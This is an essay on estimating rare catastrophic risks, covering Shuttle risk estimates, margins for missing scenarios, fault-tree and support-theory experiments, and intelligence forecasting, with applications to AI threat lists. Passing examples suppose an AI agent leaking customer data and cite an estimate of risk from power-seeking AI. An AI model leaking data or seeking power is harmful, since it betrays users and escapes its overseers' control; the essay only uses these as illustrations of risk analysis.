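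Feynman's best evidence was that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100 but probably not 1 in 1,000. Each Shuttle also had two boosters, which doubled the risk. The 18 successful motors cited in the joint's retention rationale were weak evidence of reliability, because even if 1 motor in 25 failed, 18 in a row would work about 48% of the time.

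He also objected to how managers interpreted damage. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

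The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger was the first loss, and Columbia, in 2003, was the second. Insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole on the way back to Earth. As with Challenger, seven people died, and NASA had seen similar damage on earlier flights.

Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68. If the risk on every flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least two Shuttles was 39%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was less than one in a million. But the 24 successful flights before Challenger gave little evidence about which estimate was right, because the probability of such a run was 79% under the engineers' estimate and nearly 100% under the managers'. In 1985, anyone who wanted to know who was right had to look at other rockets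 or at the damaged O-rings.

Engineers disagreed about the risk from the main engines alone. The manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, while NASA's engineers at Marshall estimated 1 in 300. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but even if the chance of failure was 1 in 300, there was about a 64% chance of seeing no such loss, so it is impossible to tell from the record which group was closer.

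### The later estimates

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected the main risk analyses of the Shuttle in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The table adds the figures that Feynman reported and the Shuttle's final record.

| Estimate | Date | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| J. H. Wiggins Co. | 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
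| R. K. Weatherwax | 1983 | 1 in 35 |
| NASA managers | 1986 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers | 1986 | 1 in 100 |
| NASA, limited PRA | 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| NASA, limited analysis | 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, full PRA | 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Actual record | 1981–2011 | 1 in 68 |

The 1982 range rested on engineering judgement. Jones describes a safety study from this period in which the analysts had a record of about one booster failure in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the data had been gathered and then disregarded, apparently at the sponsor's direction. Weatherwax relied more on the data and came much closer to the eventual record. A number chosen by a sponsor looks more scientific than a one-sided retention rationale but can be just as misleading.

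Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) did not prevent the loss of Columbia in 2003 either, although NASA had been using it for years. NASA's 1998 estimate of the risk was lower than its 1995 estimate. Only the full models that NASA built after the second accident match the record well, and the analysts who built them already knew how both Shuttles had been lost.

In 2011, Teri Hamlin and colleagues used the latest model to estimate the risk of each earlier flight, given the Shuttle's design at the time. They put the first flight's risk at 1 in 12. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s, the risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began to hit the Orbiter. Changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%.

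These figures also come from a model, and may be somewhat high for the early years. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance of losing none of them would have been only 12%, though NASA may have been lucky. Even half that risk would have been about four times the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100.

### A margin for what the model leaves out

Benjamin and colleagues wanted to know how much a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for a new system is likely to underestimate the risk. An analyst who adds up the risk from each scenario leaves out what they call "unknown" scenarios, which nobody has thought of, and counts too little risk from "underappreciated" ones, which people have thought of but wrongly dismissed. Other errors can make the total too high, but omissions can only lower it.

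Many of the missing scenarios involve parts that affect each other in ways no designer intended. For example, a booster seal is not meant to affect the fuel tank, or the tank's foam to affect the wing. Testing one subsystem at a time tends to miss such interactions. Flight tests of the whole vehicle could reveal them, but they are too expensive to run enough times to demonstrate a low probability of failure.

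Engineers knew about the O-rings and the foam before the two Shuttle accidents, but underappreciated the scenarios that caused them. To measure the effect, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the high early risks from boosters and debris in Hamlin's model with the much lower values from the end of the programme, as if the accidents had never revealed the problem. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found.

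Other rockets show a similar pattern. Among launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1999, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Better technology explains part of this difference, so missing scenarios can't account for all of it. But Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, also report that new launch vehicles have failed significantly more often in early flights than PRAs predicted.

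The remedy that Benjamin and colleagues propose is a margin. If *m* is the ratio of the missing risk to the risk in the model, then:

total risk = modelled risk × (1 + *m*)

Suppose NASA will accept at most a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew on a first flight, and *m* is 4. The PRA must then come out at 1 in 500 or better. Projects at NASA routinely keep reserves for cost and weight in the same way. The suggested values depend on how an organization builds the system as well as on the system itself:

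| Margin *m* | Conditions | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or equivalent, with risk no longer falling | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Little time pressure, safety first, familiar technology | Delta |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure, cost and schedule at least as important as safety | Atlas |
| About 4 | Significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, new technology | Shuttle |
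| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, new technology | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz |

These are rough guidelines from a handful of programmes. The value for Delta is cautious, because the analysis found almost no missing risk on its first flights. Delta was based on the Thor rocket, and its engineers had already learned from Thor's failures. The margins apply only when added to a full PRA that agrees with experience from similar systems, and they cannot correct an analysis that deliberately leaves out important sources of risk.

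In effect, the margin quantifies Kaplan and Garrick's catch-all category, which people tend to neglect. A new system has hardly any record from which to estimate the margin, so Benjamin and colleagues use records from the early years of other systems.

The margin can change a decision whether to fly, but it does not help choose between the threats on a list because it leaves their order unchanged. A general safeguard, such as a way for the crew to escape, would also reduce the missing risk. The Apollo spacecraft had a launch escape system, which the Shuttle lacked.

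AI has a short record, and its developers work under heavy time pressure with new technology, which would put it in the last two rows of the table. If a model of AI accidents gave a 1% chance of catastrophe, adding margins of 4 to 9 times that estimate would raise it to between 5% and 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because no one has a full PRA of AI or a set of similar systems to check it against. The direction of the error is easier to apply to AI than its size. A total built up from listed scenarios is more likely to be too low than too high, unless the analysts have exaggerated the scenarios they included.

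The risk missing from estimates may not shrink as quickly for AI as it did for rockets. Across the launch systems that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the total risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers found and fixed the cause of each failure. This works only if the programme can survive its failures and the design stays much the same from one flight to the next. After more than 80 Shuttle flights, one change in how workers applied the foam made it more dangerous. AI companies replace whole models within months, so a good record with one model is only partial evidence about the next.

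## Experiments on how lists and scenarios change probability judgements

In the 1970s, long before Benjamin and colleagues proposed a margin for missing scenarios, psychologists measured a related mistake by showing people lists of reasons a car might not start. When a list was incomplete, people gave too little probability to the missing causes. In later experiments, people who imagined several futures in detail made what looks like the opposite mistake, giving those futures probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

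### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted in 2012) pointed out in *Fault Trees* that designers draw fault trees in many formats, sometimes unintentionally. To test whether the format matters, the researchers showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failed starts each branch would cause, and the instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover everything.

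The experimenters then repeated the test with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for both groups, shown here as percentages of failed starts.

| Cause | Students, full tree | Students, tree A | Students, tree B | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, tree A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed | 41 | 48 |
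| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 | 11 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed | 10 | 23 |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 | 25 | removed |
| Engine | 8 | 12 | removed | 5 | 7 |
| Mischief | 5 | removed | 7 | 3 | removed |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 | 6 | 22 |
| "All other problems" if fully adjusted | | 47 | 61 | | 44 |

Students who saw tree A should have moved the shares of the three missing branches into "all other problems", raising it from 8% to 47%. They raised it to only 14% and gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. The mechanics gave it 22%, which was better but still only half of what it should have been. There were only 29 mechanics, so the exact size of their error is uncertain. A second study found the same result, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start.

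People ranked battery ahead of fuel and fuel ahead of engine whichever tree they saw, so the missing branches would have mattered little to someone who only wanted to rank the listed causes. But the mechanics who saw the full tree ranked ignition second, at 25%, and nobody working from tree A, which omitted ignition, would have spent anything on it.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for the error. People may not think of a cause unless the tree reminds them of it. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a corroded cable under "battery" when the designer put it elsewhere. Or they may trust the designer to have listed everything important, which would be a sensible reason to keep the last category small. Russo and Kolzow found that failing to think of causes was a general problem and that unclear categories made it worse, but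 they could not trace any of the error to trust in the designer. Trust could still matter for a government's risk list, which people may trust more than a psychologist's diagram of a car.

Asking people to think of more causes, so that they overlook fewer, can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to produce more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who produced fewer. They found the longer task difficult and apparently concluded that other causes must be rare. This happened mainly with people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more judged by the causes they had recalled, so producing more causes ought to help specialists. Specialists were also more accurate at the outset, although they too failed to adjust fully for missing branches.

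How a designer divides up the causes also affects people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within a branch made little difference. If the same effect holds for AI threats, whoever writes the list could raise a threat's share of a panel's concern from 20% to about 26% by splitting it into two rows.

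### Imagining the break-up of Canada

Businesses pay scenario consultants to make them less sure of the future they expect. Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises on political experts as part of the research for his book on expert judgement. The experts imagined different ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop, then estimated how likely the outcomes were.

According to a 2006 summary on the economics website Econlib, the experts' probabilities added up to roughly 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. At most one of the outcomes could happen, so some of the estimates were too high. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, which made their forecasts less accurate.

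Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who are more open-minded and usually forecast better. In this exercise, the foxes who specialized in the country concerned did worst. They knew enough to invent a convincing route to each outcome and were willing to take it seriously, while the hedgehogs dismissed the stranger stories. This is a problem for scenario workshops, because most organizers would want to invite open-minded specialists.

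The experts began with one vague possibility, that Canada might break up. After the exercise they had several detailed stories, such as one in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable, because more things have to happen for it to come true. Slovic and colleagues describe the same problem outside the laboratory. An engineer who tries to reassure an audience by listing the unlikely ways that buried nuclear waste could escape may leave people thinking that they had no idea so much could go wrong.

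### Support theory

The usual explanation for both kinds of error comes from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some "support", meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is A's share of the total:

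P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting an event H into described parts H₁ and H₂ generally adds support, or at least does not reduce it:

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

Suppose that an AI agent has leaked customer data and a team wants to know why. "An outside attack" and "something else" each have a support of 4, so the team gives an attack a probability of 50%. Someone then replaces "something else" with "a faulty permission setting", "a badly written instruction" and "misuse by an employee". If each of these has a support of 2, the alternatives now total 6, and the probability of an attack falls to 4/10, or 40%, even though the team has learned nothing new about the leak.

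The formula also shows how probability estimates can add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each with support 1. A person who judges one of them lumps the other three together as "anything else", which might have support of only 2 instead of 3. Each outcome then gets 1/(1 + 2), or 33%, and the four add up to 133%. With only two outcomes, there is nothing to lump together, so the total should be 100%.

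Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on doctors and medical students. They asked 52 expert physicians about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged only one of four outcomes:

- dying in hospital (average estimate 14%)
- leaving hospital but dying within a year (26%)
- living for between one and ten years (55%)
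- living for more than ten years (69%)

These add up to 164%. When medical students judged the same patient, half estimated the chance that he would die in hospital and half the chance that he would survive his stay. Their averages were 21% and 78%, which add up to 99%, as the theory predicts.

The same theory applies to the car example. In another test, doctors read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. A second group saw the same list with appendicitis and two other diagnoses added, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

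A more charitable reading of these results is that people may reasonably infer that an outcome is not far-fetched if a researcher asks about it. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this inference could play a part, but not that it explains everything. It should also have pushed the total above 100% when there were only two outcomes, and it did not. The physicians in the heart attack study also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

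The wording of a list can change people's decisions as well as their probability estimates. Redelmeier and colleagues described the same patient, who had fever and headache, to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did.

### How the split can decide the answer

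Support theory describes a psychological effect, but splitting a question can also distort an estimate through arithmetic alone. Many people hesitate to call anything more than 99% likely or less than 1% likely. This hesitation has little effect on a single question but a large one when an analyst combines many answers.

Suppose that a disaster requires 100 steps, and that the analyst gives each step a probability of at most 99%, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the disaster can then be no higher than:

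0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Another analyst describes the same disaster as something that could happen by any of 100 independent routes and gives each route at least 1%. The probability that at least one of them leads to disaster can then be no lower than:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

So one analyst can't go above 37% and the other can't go below 63%, before either has considered any evidence about the disaster. The limits depend heavily on the number of parts.

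| Number of parts | Highest possible answer with required steps | Lowest possible answer with independent routes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

The error is greatest when the true probabilities are extreme. If each of the 100 routes really has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the true total is about 1%, and the floor has inflated it by a factor of more than 60.

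Few analysts use 100 steps, but the effect is noticeable with fewer steps if people are more reluctant to assign high probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI has six steps, for instance, and anyone who gave each step at most 90% would get a total of at most about 53%.

Ignoring dependence between the parts is a separate problem. It usually makes the total probability too low when every step is required, as with the backup pumps at Surry, and too high when any one of several routes would be enough. If all 100 routes require someone to steal a model, and the chance of theft is 5%, the total cannot exceed 5%.

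The survey by Saeri and colleagues shows why this matters for AI. If the 18 risks that their experts put at 10% or more were independent, and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the panel's answers imply only that this chance is at least 21.5%, the panel's figure for its highest single risk. Because that range is so wide, the number of risks listed could greatly affect an estimate of the total. Asking experts directly for the chance of any catastrophe would be a useful check.

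### Which judgement was closer to the truth

In the car experiment, people's answers depended on which tree they saw, so at least one set of answers was wrong. The experiment does not show that the full tree gave the right answers, because the "fully adjusted" figures come from other people's guesses and nobody compared them with garage records. Students and mechanics who saw the same full tree disagreed widely, giving the battery 26% and 41% respectively. The longer list of diagnoses probably helped the doctors, since appendicitis is a common cause of pain in that part of the body, but the patient was invented and had no true diagnosis.

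When estimates can be checked against known rates, no single way of asking is reliably more accurate. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which people estimated how deadly various illnesses were. People who were asked for influenza's death rate put it at 393 per 100,000 cases. Those who were told how many people catch influenza and asked how many die gave a number equivalent to 6 per 100,000, much closer to the true rate of 1. For mumps, the first question produced an estimate of 44 and the second 114, so the first was closer to the true rate of 12.

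Tetlock's evidence is stronger because the experts' totals were impossible and events went the other way. But it is a small test, covering only two countries with one outcome each. Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by little more than one percentage point, so an expert who had given secession a fairly high probability would have looked wise if a small share of them had voted differently. The total of 158% would be an error whatever the voters did.

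Imagining scenarios can still be useful, because the purpose is often to find a threat that nobody had considered. A team can keep the new threat while ignoring how likely it feels after the session.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to force the probabilities to add up to 100%. This removes the contradiction but not necessarily the bias. In an invented example, experts first give Canada a 70% chance of staying together and a 30% chance of breaking up. After a day of imagining ways it could break up, they still give 70% to staying together, but their probabilities for the various break-ups now add up to 88%. Dividing everything by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% but leaves break-up at 56%, almost twice the original estimate. The people in the car experiment had to make their answers add up to 100 from the start, and they still made the error. One American forecasting tournament trained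 people to think of more futures while keeping their totals at 100%.

Most AI threats are not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. A team can instead ask one group for the probability that at least one of the listed harms will happen and another group for the probability of each harm separately. If the separate estimates imply a much higher combined probability, even after allowing for overlap, the way the team split the list is a likely cause.

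A team can also estimate the catch-all category separately, before anyone sees the list. The best starting point is a record of past surprises, which Benjamin and colleagues used to set their margins for new rockets. For AI, someone could take a threat list from three years ago and count how many later incidents fit none of its entries. If 12 out of 60 did not fit, 20% would be a reasonable first guess for the catch-all's share of next year's incidents. That figure would be a poor guide to catastrophes, because nearly all of the 60 incidents would be small.

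Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A team that has written two pages about an AI-designed virus should not compare it with the single line "other biological threats". People are often too confident in the scenario they favour, and writing out the alternatives tends to lower that confidence.

Tversky and Koehler found that totals exceed 100% by less when people estimate frequencies ("how many times in 100?"). But the car experiment already asked for frequencies, so asking for them does not solve the problem of missing branches. Statistical models avoid the problem of vivid stories, and an essay in Cato Unbound reports that they outperformed both foxes and hedgehogs in Tetlock's research. They need past cases, though, so they cannot be used for the threats where the wording of a list matters most.

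For those threats, a team can at least measure how much the choice of rows affects its experts' answers by running its own version of the car experiment. It gives half of the experts the full list and the other half a list with some rows merged or removed, then compares their answers. If a threat ranks first on both lists, its position probably does not depend on the choice of rows. If it ranks first only when split in two, the team should settle how to define it before deciding how much to spend on it.

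## Warning and forecasting in US intelligence

The doctors in the support theory experiments gave percentages, so anyone could add them up and see the mistake. Intelligence analysts usually give their estimates in words, which can hide a large disagreement. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped found American intelligence analysis, discovered this in 1951 while serving on the Board of National Estimates, which reviewed the government's most important intelligence assessments.

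### What "serious possibility" meant

That March, the Board approved an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia within the year. The Board wrote in its key sentence that an attack was a "serious possibility". As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

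No invasion came, but without a number in the estimate, nobody could check how accurate it had been. The same problem may have contributed to the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba ten years later, in 1961. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recount in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the American military chiefs gave the invasion roughly a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he apparently took to mean better odds.

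Kent and a colleague drew up a table that tied five phrases to ranges of odds. "Probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a false precision. He gave up trying to make it official. In 2015, the National Intelligence Council recommended a similar scale with seven steps. Even such a scale loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts to match common verbal categories, which made the forecasts less accurate.

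Kent reserved the word "possible", used on its own, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He hoped it would prompt readers to make contingency plans, but warned that it would stop working if analysts used it for too many trivial things. A threat list would likewise stop prompting plans if it included too many trivial threats.

### Suicide hijackings before September 2001

By 2001, American officials faced far more possible threats than they could plan for. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, estimated that there had been tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. He was testifying to the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the al Qaeda attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. In *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, the commission blamed failures of imagination, policy,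 capabilities and management.

"Failure of imagination" suggests that nobody had thought of using an airliner as a weapon. In fact, several people had:

- In 1995, a member of a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters.
- In August 1998, intelligence agencies received a report, which they could not confirm, that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center.
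- The same year, Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The officials taking part found no clear way to stop it.
- In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things al Qaeda might try.
- Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

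Officials were slower to imagine how large an attack could be, or that it could begin inside the country. A week before the 11 September attacks, which killed thousands, Clarke urged the national security adviser to picture the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans. Military planners assumed that a hijacked plane would come from abroad, giving them time to intercept it.

Suicide hijacking was already on the list of scenarios, so adding it again would have changed little. The FAA's analysts had also roughly judged its probability. They thought it unlikely because al Qaeda wanted to free prisoners, and hijackers who killed themselves could not negotiate for a release. Estimating a scenario's probability does not help if the reasoning behind the estimate is wrong.

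Officials also disagreed about al Qaeda as a whole. Clarke described one camp that saw it as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months, and another that saw it as the spearhead of a radical movement. Nobody forced them to settle the question, and the last national estimate on terrorism before the attacks, from 1997, mentioned Osama bin Laden in three sentences.

Twenty deaths in two years is the same expected loss as a 1 in 150 chance, in the same period, of an attack that kills 3,000. Anyone who thought such an attack was more likely than that should have worried about it more than about the regular toll. For an attack that killed 300, the break-even chance would have been 1 in 15.

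After Pearl Harbor, US intelligence agencies developed a method for turning scenarios into warnings. Analysts think through how an enemy could mount a surprise attack, identify signs that would give it away, collect intelligence on those signs, and arrange defences against the most dangerous possibilities. The 9/11 Commission found that the agencies had not regularly applied this method to al Qaeda, except for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It believed that red-team analysis of a hijacking would soon have revealed that the attackers lacked someone willing to die who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been an obvious sign to look for. In July 2001, the FBI did report possible terrorist interest in aircraft training in Arizona, and in August, Zacarias Moussaoui was arrested after behaving suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota.

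This looks easier in hindsight than it was. A red team that studied 50 kinds of attack might have produced hundreds of signs to watch for, and the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, which was struggling to find about ten analysts for its new strategic branch, would still have had to choose among them. But some defences did not depend on that choice. Stronger cockpit doors, which the Commission mentions, would have been useful against ordinary hijackers too.

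### Forty-five minutes of training

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran forecasting tournaments for university teams. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, used its first year to compare ways of training forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive no training, scenario training or probability training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

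Scenario training taught volunteers to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also taught them not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%, the mistake that Tetlock's experts had made about Canada. Probability training taught volunteers to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The volunteers worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

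The tournament used a version of the Brier score that also counts the error on the event *not* happening. For a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. Lower is still better. These are the average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| How people worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
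| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In a team | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| In a team | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
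| In a team | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, scenario training beat no training (p < .001), and probability training beat scenario training (p = .026). If probability and scenario training were equally effective, a gap at least as large as the one between them would occur in about one trial in 40.

Scenario training helped mostly in the first week, when it improved the average score across the three ways of working from 0.43 to 0.39. After that, it changed the score by less than 0.01. Probability training improved the score by about 0.04 or more in every period. Perhaps imagining alternatives is most useful before much news has come in, though the trial was not designed to test this.

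The project dropped scenario training as a separate course after the first year. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), which covers all four years, found that training of less than an hour improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. By then the course also included some advice on imagining possible futures. Choosing the right people improved accuracy more than training did. In the second year, the project put the 60 generalists who had been most accurate in earlier rounds into teams of "superforecasters". Their first-week score was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with probability training (lower is better).

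These forecasters didn't have to identify threats themselves, because IARPA supplied the questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Most concerned events less than a year away. A volunteer who thought of a danger that wasn't on the list had nowhere to enter it and would have received no credit for it. The trial is therefore good evidence that probability training helps people answer questions they are given, but it can't show whether scenario training would have helped them think of better ones.

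One question did end in a surprise. In September 2011, forecasters had to estimate the probability that government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Better average accuracy therefore does not guarantee a better forecast of an unusual event, though a result on one question is not enough to reject training.

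### The record of working analysts

Mandel and Irwin report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021) that most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. One Canadian unit did, and from 2005 to 2011 its 15 analysts for the Middle East and Africa attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts. The finished reports contained only words, so readers had to infer the probabilities from the wording, much as Kent's State Department colleague had.

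Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 of these forecasts against what happened. A typical one gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their Brier score, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, was 0.074. Giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240.

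Unlike most experts in such studies, the analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found that changing every 75% to 90% and every 90% to 100%, and lowering the low numbers to match, would have removed most of the calibration error. They had left out forecasts with unclear outcomes, about a fifth of those with numbers, but including them raised the score only to 0.090.

A reply, *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), suggested that many of the questions were easy. Nearly all the forecasts (96%) looked less than a year ahead, and more than half earned a perfect or nearly perfect score. The tournament's best teams had done about as well over similar periods. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up study of 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the analysts' skill. For example, forecasts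 singled out as key judgements did as well as the rest.

Tetlock and Mellers also objected that nobody would praise analysts whose only miss was a world war, and this objection is harder to answer. If the Canadian analysts had given a war a probability of zero and it had broken out, their average Brier score would have worsened by only 1/1,514, or less than 0.001. If they had never thought of the war, their score would not have changed at all. Unlike the tournament volunteers, these analysts chose what to forecast, but the study scored only the forecasts they wrote down.

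### Tests of structured analytic techniques

After 11 September and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress required American analysts to use "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) complain in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that agencies adopted the techniques because respected insiders recommended them, without testing whether they worked.

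The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

This can produce odd rankings. Suppose four pieces of evidence strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, for a score of −2. Hypothesis B has no supporting evidence and one mild contradiction, for a score of −1, so the technique ranks B above A.

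In one controlled test, 50 British analysts read about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes in an invented region. They knew the size of each tribe and had 12 clues, such as his age and language. Half had just learned Heuer's technique and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst estimated the probability that the man belonged to each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 154% without the technique and 177% with it. The average error was 21 percentage points without it and 26 with it.

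Mandel and Tetlock cite this experiment as evidence that the technique makes analysts less consistent. With only 25 people in each group, the gaps in both the totals and the errors could be due to chance, but the results make a large benefit on this task unlikely. The technique's one clear advantage was that its users were much better at telling which clues were informative, but this did not make their probabilities more accurate.

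Simply adjusting each analyst's four answers afterwards so that they added up to 100% helped far more, cutting the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

The task was artificial, since real analysts rarely know how common each clue is in each group. Heuer said he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not copy exactly how agencies use his technique, and to rely on common sense instead. His objection to this experiment is reasonable, but it doesn't justify requiring the technique by law before anyone has run a better experiment. The test also supplied all four hypotheses. A technique that helps analysts think of a fifth could be valuable even if it doesn't improve their probability estimates.

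### From a scenario to a question with an answer

In 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock proposed clusters of short-range questions meant to show early which scenario the world is moving towards. In a passage quoted in Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they say that scenarios often give too broad a view of the future to be useful, while forecasts give one that is too narrow.

The hijacking case can show how one such question would work. The probabilities here are invented.

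1. **Scenario.** Al Qaeda members seize large airliners in the United States and crash them into buildings.
2. **Early indicator.** At least one of them must know how to fly a large jet, so some may take lessons.
3. **Question.** By 31 December 2001, will the FBI identify a suspected extremist who is learning to fly large jets at an American school? (The agency would have to define "suspected extremist" first.)
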